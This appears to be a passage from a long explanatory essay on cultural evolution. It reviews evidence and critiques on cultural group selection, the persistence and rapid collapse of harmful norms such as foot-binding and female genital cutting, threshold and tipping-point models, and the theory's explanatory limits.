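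Richerson, Baldini and colleagues made the case for the theory in 2016, in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*. They add that institutions are hard for outsiders to copy because outsiders rarely see all the rules working together.

### Four routes

Groups can spread their norms by conquest. The losers may die, flee or join the winners, as when people captured by the Comanche, and their children, became Comanche within a generation or two. A group's norms can also spread because the group grows faster than others. In the twentieth-century United States, differences in birth rates changed the relative size of Protestant churches more than conversion did.

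People may also move to groups that work better. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, participants readily left groups whose members could not punish each other for groups whose members could. In real life, migrants can bring norms from less successful groups into more successful ones, and their children often keep some of their parents' values.

Finally, a group can imitate a more successful one. In the nineteenth century, German dye companies hired university-trained chemists and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 they dominated a market that British firms had created. British and American firms later copied the laboratories on a large scale. Imitation can spread a practice within decades without any group disappearing, whereas conquest and differential growth usually take much longer.

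### Clans in New Guinea

*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) is the best-known attempt to measure the slow route, selection through group extinction. It used anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea. Among the Mae Enga, about 18% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Most members of a defeated clan survived and scattered to relatives in other clans.

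At these rates, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a norm that benefits its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose clans without the norm disappear at the median rate, clans with it never do, and the survivors divide to fill the empty land. The norm then takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to go from 10% of clans to 90%. It would take longer if the norm had only a modest effect on who wins. Conquest at this pace can't explain norms that change within a lifetime, though it might help explain why societies have grown over the last ten thousand years.

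Even this may overstate how much selection there was. Turchin points out in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that the fighting was mostly between clans of the same people, who presumably shared most of their norms. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, so one people can rarely have replaced another. Refugees who joined other clans could also have taken their norms with them, so a clan's customs could have survived its destruction.

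### How different are neighbouring groups?

In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared cultural differences between neighbouring countries with genetic differences between neighbouring populations. They measured cultural differences using answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about attitudes and beliefs. Cultural *F*ₛₜ was roughly ten times as large as genetic *F*ₛₜ. The formula for the two villages therefore implies that a norm could spread through group competition with about a tenth of the benefit that a gene would need.

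This answers, at least for culture, the old argument that human groups are too mixed for selection between them to matter. But it shows only that there is room for selection. Two countries can differ greatly in their attitudes even if neither country's attitudes help it grow or win wars.

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) looked for such differences among peoples who compete. The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herd livestock in northern Kenya, where they fight over pasture and water and raid each other's animals. In the study, 759 people from nine clans said whether they agreed with 49 norms about matters such as family life, crime and raiding.

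*F*ₛₜ between the four peoples ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, so a norm's benefit would need to be roughly 5 to 11 times its cost. Between clans of the same people, and between territorial sections of the Turkana, *F*ₛₜ was only 0.002 to 0.058. The largest genetic *F*ₛₜ in a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002, which would require a benefit 500 times the cost.

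If competition between culturally different groups has selected norms of cooperation, people should feel most obliged to help those who are culturally similar. Handley and Mathew then tested this prediction by asking participants to judge 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock. Depending on the participant, the stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another people. According to ProSocial World's (2020) summary of the study, participants endorsed cooperation in well over 80% of cases when the stranger belonged to their own people and in 40–60% otherwise. In the statistical model, raising *F*ₛₜ from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the chance that a participant would endorse cooperating.

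The results matched the prediction, but the test was not very demanding. The analysis assigned the same *F*ₛₜ value, an average over all the pairs of peoples, to nearly everyone who judged a story about another people. It therefore shows little more than that herders feel less obligation to members of rival peoples, which most theories would predict. Hostility might also cause cultural differences, if people stop learning from their enemies. Geographic distance had no clear effect of its own, but it correlated with *F*ₛₜ at 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate.

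The Rendille don't fit the pattern, because they were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, who are culturally closer to them. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak, and need the Samburu as allies. If elders can negotiate a norm like that, they could have negotiated other norms.

### Competition between firms and states

Handley and Mathew think the most direct evidence for the theory is a study that found that more competition between firms increased cooperation within them. This is closer to a test of cause and effect than a comparison of four peoples is. But workers may cooperate more because they fear for their jobs, without any change in which firms survive. Evidence of selection would have to show that uncooperative firms shrank, lost staff or copied their rivals.

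In a 2020 study of states, Thomas Currie, Peter Turchin and others mapped the largest societies in Africa, Europe and Asia over 3,000 years. Large societies were more common near the Eurasian steppe and where people had farmed for longer. The researchers treated nearness to the steppe as a sign of more intense warfare, but it is an indirect measure. Neighbouring states are also not independent cases.

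New Guinea seems to contradict the idea that war builds large societies. People there have farmed for almost as long as in the Fertile Crescent, and by one estimate 35% of Mae Enga men died in war, yet no states arose. Turchin replies that mountains and forest kept the wars small, so they selected between clans rather than whole peoples. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can predict the scale at which selection will occur in a region.

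### Is it really group selection?

Researchers disagree even about how much disagreement remains. The biologist David Sloan Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, wrote that only a few doubters remained among qualified scientists. But the 2016 article by Richerson and colleagues appeared with 27 commentaries, including one titled "The sketch is blank".

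The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, complains that people use "group selection" for any contest between groups and for traits that a group's members happen to share. On shared traits, he quotes the biologist George Williams's remark that a fleet herd of deer is really a herd of fleet deer. For Pinker, natural selection requires many rounds of copying, random errors and success measured in number of copies. He argues that the Roman Empire expanded but didn't split into many small Roman Empires that inherited its institutions with random changes, and that its leaders designed institutions deliberately. He concludes that "group selection" adds little to historians' ordinary observation that well-organized states beat their neighbours.

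I think Pinker is right about the loose usage, and one empire's conquests are weak evidence of selection. But his definition is stricter than the theory requires. The Price equation applies whether people change their norms by accident or design, as long as groups differ and some leave more successors. The theory also adds quantities that historians don't usually measure. For example, it implies that a norm with a modest benefit can't spread this way among almost identical clans.

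Pinker also objects that self-interest explains cooperation well enough. People help relatives, trade favours and protect their reputations, and these habits extend to strangers. He argues that if selection between groups had made humans self-sacrificing, soldiers would volunteer to die, but armies have relied on conscription, indoctrination and the threat of execution. Turkana warriors, too, face beatings if they desert.

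Richerson and colleagues reply that cultural group selection doesn't require altruism. It can favour rewards and punishments that make cooperation worthwhile for each person, so the beatings fit their theory too. Pinker accepts that a group that is good at coercing its members might expand. His objection is stronger against the further claim that life under such norms selected genes for loyalty and obedience. Richerson and colleagues concede that strong evidence for this kind of genetic change exists only for traits like lactase persistence, which don't directly affect behaviour.

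Self-interest also does not explain where norms of cooperation stop. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding accounts for half of all deaths among adult men, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples and forbid them only against fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million and most of whom a herder will never meet. Handley and Mathew argue that people bargaining for their own benefit would have extended the ban to neighbouring peoples. This is their best argument, although a ban may also be easier to agree on and enforce among people who share a language. If Handley and Mathew are right, group selection has little to do with the general good, since a norm that helps each people against its rivals can leave all of them worse off.

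Another objection is that imitating successful groups may just be payoff-biased copying. A farmer who sees richer people across the river using a better plough can copy it and benefit at once, and it doesn't matter that they belong to another group. But someone who adopts a ban on cattle theft alone gives up stealing and still gets robbed, so the ban is beneficial only when most of the group adopts it. Group selection adds something to payoff bias only for norms that require this kind of group-wide change, which are also the hardest to copy.

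Less successful groups also tend to adopt only some of a successful group's customs. Carlos Santana and colleagues objected in a 2016 commentary that group selection may not explain which customs they adopt. To answer this objection, researchers would need to follow groups over time and record which customs each group borrowed and whether the group did better afterwards. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet accurately estimated the strength of any of these processes.

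## Why do harmful norms last, and what makes norms change fast?

The New Guinea estimates imply that competition between groups takes centuries to spread a useful norm. It is unlikely to remove a harmful one any faster, and it can't remove one that all the competing groups share. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, then gave up the custom within a few decades. A theory of norms has to explain both why such a custom lasts and why it can end so quickly.

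### Two meanings of "harmful"

Biologists call a trait maladaptive if it lowers fitness, so that people who have it leave fewer surviving descendants. In everyday speech, a harmful norm makes people's lives worse. A custom of giving babies dirty water does both. But a couple who use contraception to have one child instead of six lower their fitness and may be happier for it. A norm that gives women no say in how many children they have could raise fitness while making women's lives worse.

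Female genital cutting is the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It lowers welfare, since it can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Yet where men refuse to marry uncut women, parents who spare their daughter may have fewer grandchildren. Selection on genes depends on fitness, and the spread of a custom depends on what people notice, admire or fear, so neither process inherently tends to improve welfare.

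### How harmful variants spread

People who copy a successful person often can't tell which habits caused the success. A trainee who admires a surgeon may copy her stitching, her long hours and her smoking. If the stitching helps more than the smoking hurts, copying everything still benefits the trainee, and the smoking spreads too. People also copy purchases that signal status. Cordes and Henkel (2025), in *Enhanced "Green Nudging"*, point out that this can become a race that uses a lot of resources, and nobody gains rank if everyone buys a bigger car.

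Some beliefs survive because they are hard to test. Suppose 80% of patients with a fever recover without treatment, but only 75% recover if a doctor bleeds them. A doctor who bleeds 20 patients sees about 15 recover and may well credit the bleeding. Detecting the difference reliably would take a trial with more than 1,000 patients in each group.

Other norms made sense under conditions that have since changed. Urging guests to eat more is kind where people are often hungry, but less so where many are overweight. *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Mehdi Shadmehr that partly explains why such norms are slow to change. In the model, people want to act as others do but are unsure what others now think. They all know how people behaved in the past, so they give that too much weight, and behaviour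 changes more slowly than opinion.

Punishment can also keep almost any rule in place. But a harmful norm can last without punishment in a coordination trap, where everyone would be better off changing together but nobody gains by changing alone. If guests take a modest wedding as a sign of poverty, each family has a reason to borrow for a lavish one, even if all of them would prefer cheaper weddings. These families already know that weddings are expensive, so telling them won't help.

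### Why are people having fewer children?

More than half of the world's countries now have birth rates too low to maintain their populations without immigration. Rates fell as people became richer and healthier, which makes the decline the clearest candidate for a cultural trend that lowers reproductive fitness.

Parents with fewer children might have more descendants in the long run because they can invest more in each child. In 2012, Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this by tracing the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but small families still led to fewer descendants in later generations.

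According to many explanations, old motives no longer have the effects they once did. The economist Robin Hanson lists nine such explanations in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. For example, contraception separates sex from children, people pursue status through years of education, and pensions replace the support children once gave their elderly parents.

Another kind of explanation is cultural transmission, in which people learn from others how many children to want. The best evidence comes from Brazil, where the television network Rede Globo reached different towns at different times between 1965 and 1990. Most of the women in its soap operas had one child or none. La Ferrara and colleagues found that the network's arrival lowered fertility by about as much as 1.6 extra years of schooling for women would. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that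 the effect was stronger among women close in age to the main female characters, and in years when the plots showed people rising in society. This pattern suggests that women were copying role models, and it is hard to explain if television only gave people something else to do in the evenings. But television can't be the main cause everywhere, because birth rates in much of Europe fell long before it existed.

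Hanson also makes the more controversial claim that selection on the norms of whole groups has become much weaker over the last few centuries. If he is right, misfiring habits would go uncorrected for longer, and norms could drift at random or revert to older inclinations. He estimates that correction is now about 5.5 times slower, so a correction that once took 50 years would take 275. But he got this number by asking five language models and taking the middle answer, not by measuring it.

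The starting figure of 50 years is also doubtful. Selection through the extinction of groups was never that fast in New Guinea, although groups can imitate each other more quickly. A reader of the post objected that some subgroups, such as the Amish, still have many children and will outgrow the rest, which is selection at work. Hanson's proposal is therefore best treated as a conjecture. In *Many Culture Causes*, he used polls and language models to compare 16 possible causes of modern cultural change, and concluded that either the answer is hard to work out or many causes were strong.

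Lower fertility is another reason to treat the two meanings of harm separately. Many women wanted fewer children than their mothers had, so having fewer may have improved their lives even though it reduced their fitness.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how behaviour can change suddenly even if people's preferences hardly do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must do something before that person joins in. He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

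If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join just one rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter argued that we therefore can't safely infer what people want from what a crowd does.

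In general, if *r*(*t*) is the share of people taking part at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less, then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second crowd this happens at 1%, because only one person in 100 has a threshold of 1% or less.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes join too early or too late. At one noise level, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45% chance of joining at each step, while someone with a threshold of 50 has less than one chance in 10,000. Riots could therefore continue past a small gap in thresholds, and outcomes became much more predictable. So a single person's threshold probably matters less than Granovetter's example implies, though a wide gap can still stop a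 change that many people would join.

### Does change tip at 25%?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small committed minority can overturn a convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired players at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how big the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

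Confederates of the researchers then began to use a different name and never gave it up. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one matched pair of groups, most of the others switched only in the group that had one more confederate.

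The researchers explain this with a model in which players use whichever name was more common among their recent partners. If players remember 12 partners and a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, there is about a 1.4% chance that most of a player's remembered partners used it. If only 15% are committed, the chance is about 0.07%, a twentieth as large. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch, so a large enough minority can set off a cascade, while a slightly smaller one keeps losing its converts.

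Centola and colleagues emphasize that 25% is not a universal constant. In their model, the tipping point rises if people remember more encounters or favour the established convention. The experiment also had no groups between 21% and 25%, so it shows only that the tipping point for this game was roughly in that range. Above all, the two names were equally good and nobody had grown up with either. People who think that a custom is right, or that their religion demands it, may not switch just because a quarter of their neighbours have.

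### Foot-binding and genital cutting

In 1996, the political scientist Gerald Mackie argued that foot-binding and female genital cutting were both conventions of the marriage market. Families treated them as signs that a girl would be a faithful wife, so a family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's chances of marrying. Chinese reformers solved this problem by founding societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so girls with natural feet could still find husbands. In one rural district south of Beijing, foot-binding went from nearly universal to practically unknown among girls in about thirty years.

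The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly women in rural China and concluded instead that foot-binding kept young girls sitting at work that brought in income, such as spinning. If they are right, the custom ended largely because factory-made cloth made this work unprofitable, and the pledges mattered less.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested Mackie's idea for cutting. In a simple version of his argument, families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. Let *b* be the benefit of a successful marriage, *c* the harm from cutting and *x* the share of families who cut. A family that cuts expects *bx* − *c*, and one that doesn't expects *b*(1 − *x*). The two are equal when:

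*x* = (*b* + *c*) / 2*b*

The table uses invented values of 10 for *b* and 2 for *c*.

| Share of families who cut | A family that cuts expects | A family that doesn't cut expects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 0% | −2 | 10 |

When every family cuts, the payoff to a family that stops alone falls from 8 to 0, although every family would get 10 if they all stopped. If slightly more than 40% of families stop together, the rest do better by stopping too. Development agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this reasoning. These programmes typically recruit families who are willing to stop and hold a festival where they declare it publicly, in the hope that the others will then stop too.

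If the model is right, either nearly all families in a community should cut their daughters or nearly none should. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, using about 2,300 girls who were starting primary school. Parents may lie about cutting, so the researchers looked for physical evidence. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when they have her cut, and traces stay on the toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local term for being cut.

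One community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the others were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and those that didn't. Cutting and non-cutting families often lived next door.

Neighbours might still belong to separate marriage pools, each with its own norm. The researchers therefore used a timed word-association test to measure the attitudes of 2,260 adults. They expected two clusters if there were two norms, but found one broad cluster around the middle. The test results are weaker evidence than the cutting rates, because people in a coordination trap may dislike the custom they follow. The cutting rates have limits too, since some communities may have been partway through a change and some families may have planned to cut their daughters later.

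Data from Ethiopia also fit the coordination model poorly. Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, surveyed 5,163 Arsi Oromo adults. In this population, 90% of married women interviewed in 2010 had undergone cutting. Yet only 6.3% of those surveyed said they wanted it for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and about 90% thought their neighbours would disapprove of it. Some people probably hid their views, since cutting is illegal and a 2016 study using indirect questions had estimated support at 22%. But both figures are far below the near-universal support that the model requires. People were still more likely to favour cutting if those they chatted with, respected or borrowed money from also favoured it, so social influence seems to matter even without a coordination trap.

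Marriage plays some part too. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a study of an Egyptian radio campaign about the health risks of female genital cutting. Women reached by the campaign as girls were 13% less likely to have been cut, and their families received a 25% lower bride price. So some husbands' families valued cutting, but many parents accepted the lower price.

### When does change spread?

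In *The promise and the peril of using social influence* (2020), Efferson, Vogt and Fehr modelled families that all want to fit in but differ in how much they value cutting. Each family then has its own threshold for stopping, and the share who have stopped follows Granovetter's equation. Depending on how the thresholds are distributed, there may be no tipping point, even though everyone is a conformist.

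Whom a programme persuades also matters. For example, ten families might be willing to stop cutting once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9 others, respectively, have stopped. A programme can persuade two of them to stop regardless of what the others do. If it picks the two most willing, nobody follows, because the next family needs three others to have stopped. If it picks the two most resistant, the two most willing follow, then the next two, until all ten have stopped. Programmes have traditionally worked with willing families, which is probably the worst choice for spreading change.

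In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, however, the people who most favoured female genital cutting at the start responded least to persuasion. When Efferson, Vogt and Fehr built this into their simulations, the choice of whom to approach made much less difference. If people also mixed mainly with others who shared their views, approaching a random sample worked best, because it placed a few converts in every social circle. People's initial attitudes to cutting usually mattered more than anything the programme did.

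Persuasion can even backfire if a custom marks group identity. In 1956, a council of local leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned genital cutting. Many people saw the council as a tool of the colonial government, and over the next three years thousands defied the ban. Some girls cut each other with razor blades. In simulations where people try to differ from a rival group, one group can give up a custom while the other keeps it, so change rarely spreads through the whole population. The researchers suggest helping groups express their identity in a less harmful way.

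### Norms that few people privately support

A norm can also last because people misjudge what others think. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied this among young married men in Riyadh, in an experiment published in 2020. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. All the men could then choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest.

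Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The share whose wives had such jobs was only slightly higher among the informed men, and the difference could be due to chance. The husbands reported these outcomes themselves, but the result is still impressive for a single piece of information. The information worked because support for women working was higher than the men had thought. Where people overestimate support for a change, correcting them could set the change back.

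Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. If most people hide their dislike of a regime or custom, nobody, including those who dislike it, can see how close it is to collapse. Once a few speak openly, others find it safer to join them. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 were such a surprise. In a later survey he cites, about three quarters of East Germans said they had not expected the revolution at all.

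People can easily claim afterwards that they had hidden preferences. Someone who supported a regime until its last week has good reason to say that he always hated it. The Saudi study avoids this problem because it measured private opinions before anything changed.

### What laws and pledges have achieved

Laws against female genital cutting have rarely ended it by themselves. Ethiopia banned cutting in 2005, but in 2016 almost half of girls aged 15 to 19 had been cut, though some of them were cut before the ban. Kudo compared Burkina Faso, where leaders campaigned against cutting, with Mali. The two countries had similar rates among people born before the campaign, but people in Burkina Faso now dislike the practice much more. Kudo thinks this change in preferences explains most of the decline there, and adds that ending the practice completely is difficult.

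In a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, the timing of penalties and rewards matters. They work best when most people already comply, because breaking the rule then brings disgrace as well as a fine. When few people comply, an incentive can make good conduct look self-interested and so less admirable.

There is little evidence that public pledges make change spread. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich summary of the Sudanese study that declarations may only bring together families who were already inclined to stop. That study did not test any programmes, as Efferson told the journalist Dewedar, but the 2020 paper cites later research that found few signs of change spreading beyond the families a programme reached.

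Discussion within communities worked better in at least one trial. In Sierra Leone, cutting is part of Bondo, the ceremony in which girls enter a women's society. Lucia Corno and La Ferrara compared two programmes there. One held meetings about the pros and cons of cutting, including its effects on health. The other encouraged communities to keep the ceremony but replace the cutting with a symbol they chose. After three years, each had reduced a girl's chance of being cut by 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 23%. The second programme fits the advice to separate a custom from group identity, but the first did about as well without following it.

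Some families move to a milder form of female genital cutting instead of stopping. La Ferrara (2025), who has studied this in Somalia, points out that the change could either help end cutting or prolong it. Families who won't abandon cutting at once may accept a smaller change first and stop later. But the milder form does less harm, so they have less reason to stop.

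## How well does the theory of cultural evolution stand up?

Some of the best explanations of why customs last or collapse, such as those of Granovetter, Kuran and Mackie, do not depend on any theory of evolution. Critics have long asked what an evolutionary theory of culture adds to the existing social sciences.

### Does it explain, or only redescribe?

In 1999, the historian Joseph Fracchia and the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that the theory of cultural evolution adds very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they held that nothing in culture corresponds to biological reproduction or natural selection. They also thought that power and each group's particular history best explain cultural change, and that forcing culture into an evolutionary scheme leaves these out. The first objection applies mainly to memetics, since most researchers no longer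 expect ideas to behave like genes, but the second applies to the whole field.

The philosopher Elliott Sober had made a narrower objection in 1991. Even if clothing fashions compete and the fitter ones spread, we can explain why one fashion is fitter only by finding out why people like it, which is ordinary consumer psychology. The evolutionary theory seems to add only a new vocabulary. Nettle observes that the idea of a Darwinian science of culture is about forty years old, yet journals of sociology, politics and history are not full of calculations of cultural fitness. Social scientists may be neglecting a useful tool, but their neglect is some evidence that they can manage without it.

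Richerson and Boyd replied that Sober's argument assumes people are good at intuiting what happens in a population when many individuals each follow some rule. Sober had acknowledged that the models would be useful if social scientists are bad at this.

In an invented example, 30% of the cooks who don't make a certain stew take it up each year, and 30% of those who make it drop it. For a certain soup, the figures are 10% and 2%. Cooks take up the stew at three times the rate of the soup, but the stew levels off at 50% of cooks, while the soup reaches 83%. A researcher who asked only why people adopt recipes would expect the stew to be more common. In 2009, Pontus Strimling and colleagues modelled this kind of difference in how long people keep a cultural trait.

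A careful sociologist might explain the soup example correctly without a model. It is much harder to see without one that copying can spread through a population without making it better off, as in Rogers' model, or that a population can preserve a custom its members often miscopy, so the models do add something. But they depend on information about how often people adopt, drop or miscopy things, which comes from psychology and history, so Sober was right that much of the explanation lies in those fields.

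The philosopher Daniel Dennett replies instead that people often adopt practices without understanding what is good about them. Henrich's favourite example is manioc, a root that can release cyanide unless people process it properly. The bitter taste disappears before the root is safe, and symptoms of poisoning appear only well after the meal, so a cook has little chance of discovering which steps matter. Henrich concludes that the technique must have built up gradually, as people copied whatever successful households did. If so, asking cooks for their reasons would not explain why the technique works so well. However, nobody recorded how the technique developed, and the argument rests on the difficulty of imagining another way it could have happened.

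The sociologist W. G. Runciman answered Fracchia and Lewontin in *Culture does evolve*, arguing that general theories and particular histories are compatible. Biologists use both. Natural selection explains how a bird's beak can come to suit its food, and the history of one island explains why a particular bird there has the beak it does. His argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the general theory of culture is as informative as the biological one.

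### Power and deliberate choice

The complaint that these models neglect power is harder to answer. In *Cultural evolution: A review of theoretical challenges*, Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) ask whether population models should emphasize copying while leaving out coercion and institutions. They cite Tim Lewens, who calls these models "kinetic" because they treat people as interchangeable, like molecules in the kinetic theory of gases. They also worry that such models encourage the idea that people, perhaps especially those outside the West, have no say in their own culture.

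The omission can change a model's conclusions. In the village where everyone must burn grain, each villager has the same power to punish. If a chief and his guards do all the punishing, a rule that villagers hand over a tenth of their grain can last as long as the guards get their share, whatever the other villagers think of it. Modellers can include this kind of power, and Gavrilets's formula for compliance has a term for what an authority wants. But the formula takes the authority as given, and historians still have to explain how the chief got his guards.

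Researchers who agree that culture matters a great deal still disagree about how much people choose their culture. Janky (2024), in *Bringing culture back*, compares Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna with the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow. Henrich thinks people are bad at designing institutions. He cites Polynesian debates full of esoteric arguments and says bargaining power usually decides the outcome. Graeber and Wengrow cite missionaries' reports of reasoned public debate among Native North Americans.

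Both could be right about different decisions. Janky suggests that blind trial and error works when people can change a technique in small steps, but that a choice between whole ways of life benefits from careful thought beforehand. Most of Henrich and Muthukrishna's examples come from technology, so they give less reason to think that political norms arose blindly. Richerson and Boyd themselves now stress the role of deliberate choice.

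### Could the same differences arise without copying?

Two rival programmes accept evolution but give social learning a smaller role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evolutionary psychologists tend to regard genes as the most important form of inheritance, even in humans. In 1992, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described "evoked" culture, which arises when the same evolved mind responds to different conditions. They imagined jukeboxes that all hold the same songs and play one based on the place and time. All the jukeboxes in one city would play the same song, and those in another city would play a different one, without any copying between them. A human example might be the Aché of Paraguay, who share meat widely but share gathered food mostly within the family. Hunting depends more on luck than gathering does, so people anywhere might see the point of sharing meat.

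Human behavioural ecologists assume that people adjust their behaviour to whatever best serves survival and reproduction in their circumstances. They work out the best choice, given trade-offs such as the one between having more children and investing more in each, and check whether people make it. They treat how people arrive at that choice as a secondary question.

All three accounts predict that neighbours will behave alike and that distant groups will differ, so comparing societies rarely separates them. These observations would do better:

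- **Evoked culture:** groups that have never met but live under the same conditions develop the same custom, and migrants' children grow up no different from the locals.
- **Flexible optimizing:** behaviour changes soon after the payoffs do, and changes back if the payoffs do.
- **Transmission:** migrants' children who grow up in the same place still differ, in the direction of their parents' home societies.

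The studies of immigrants' children in Europe found the third pattern, though the differences were small and the parents had also passed on genes and perhaps different incomes. The end of foot-binding fits flexible optimizing if factory cloth really made the girls' work unprofitable. Low modern birth rates do not fit it, because the Swedish families who had fewer children also had fewer descendants in later generations.

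The Polar Inuit of northern Greenland provide a clearer case. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed most of their elders, and the group lost its kayaks and some of its hunting technology. Janky, following Henrich, reports that the group's hunting area and numbers then shrank drastically. The survivors did not reinvent the kayak. They took it up again in the 1860s, after Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. Neither rival explanation accounts for the decades without kayaks, because the survivors had the same kind of minds as before and a kayak would have been just as useful.

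Apes seem to develop many behaviours without copying each other. Claudio Tennie and colleagues gave captive apes the materials for behaviours found in wild groups, without any demonstration, and the apes often worked out the behaviours for themselves. Nichols and colleagues conclude that wild apes don't copy each other's techniques closely, although seeing others at work may draw their attention to the right objects.

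Young children are not obviously better than apes at solving problems alone, which counts against theories that credit humans with great intelligence for improvising solutions. Janky describes an experiment in Leipzig with about 100 children and 100 apes. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees and orangutans on tests of space, quantity and cause, and did better only at social learning, but this may be because human reasoning matures later.

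The case for transmission is therefore strong for complicated skills, such as building a kayak, that nobody could invent quickly. It is weaker for simple norms like sharing meat, because almost anyone could think of them independently.

### How good is the evidence?

Many experiments don't quite test what the theory claims. Cumulative culture is supposed to be know-how that improves over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Suppose four people in a chain each spend 15 minutes improving a paper aeroplane, and the final version flies 10 metres, while one person working alone for an hour reaches 8 metres. The chain improved the plane faster, but the person working alone might have reached 10 metres with another hour. Helena Miton and Mathieu Charbonneau pointed out in 2018 that experiments of this kind can't separate the speed of improvement from the limit on what a person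 can achieve. Similarly, Nichols and colleagues note that economic games may show that a belief goes with cooperation, but not how the belief spread or why it persists.

Modellers can build their conclusions into their definitions. In 2001, Henrich argued that new practices spread along an S-shaped curve (slow, fast, slow) if people copy each other, but not if they learn from their environment. Lewens objected that Henrich's definition of learning from the environment includes dealings with other people. The two kinds of learning overlap, so an S-shaped curve is poor evidence of copying.

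To explain why Tasmanians' toolkit shrank after rising seas cut them off from Australia, Henrich also used the model in which skill improves only if there are enough learners. Critics have disputed this explanation on empirical grounds, and it could be wrong even if the model's mathematics is correct.

Loose definitions can also protect a hypothesis from failure. Some researchers define a "high god" as one who cares about cooperation, and others as one who created the world, whether or not he cares about morality. Under the first definition, if a society's god has no link with cooperation, a defender of the hypothesis can say that he was not a high god.

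Cross-national correlations have the weaknesses already seen in the research on kinship and the Church, where allowing for shared ancestry reduced one estimate by about three quarters. Preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance, seem to be rare for the field's best-known findings. Gomes and McCullough ran one on religious priming and found no effect.

The most informative tests check predictions that would probably fail if the hypothesis were false. Gene-culture coevolution passed one such test, since people used milk before lactase persistence spread. Neighbouring groups also differ much more in culture than in genes, as cultural group selection requires.

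Other predictions failed:

- The amount of milk people used did not predict how fast the lactase variant spread.
- Nearly pure copying won the strategies tournament, not the mixture that most theorists expected.
- Cutting rates in Sudanese communities did not cluster at the extremes, as the coordination model implied.
- Among immigrants' children, the Eastern Church predicted two traits better than the Western Church did, contrary to the Church hypothesis.

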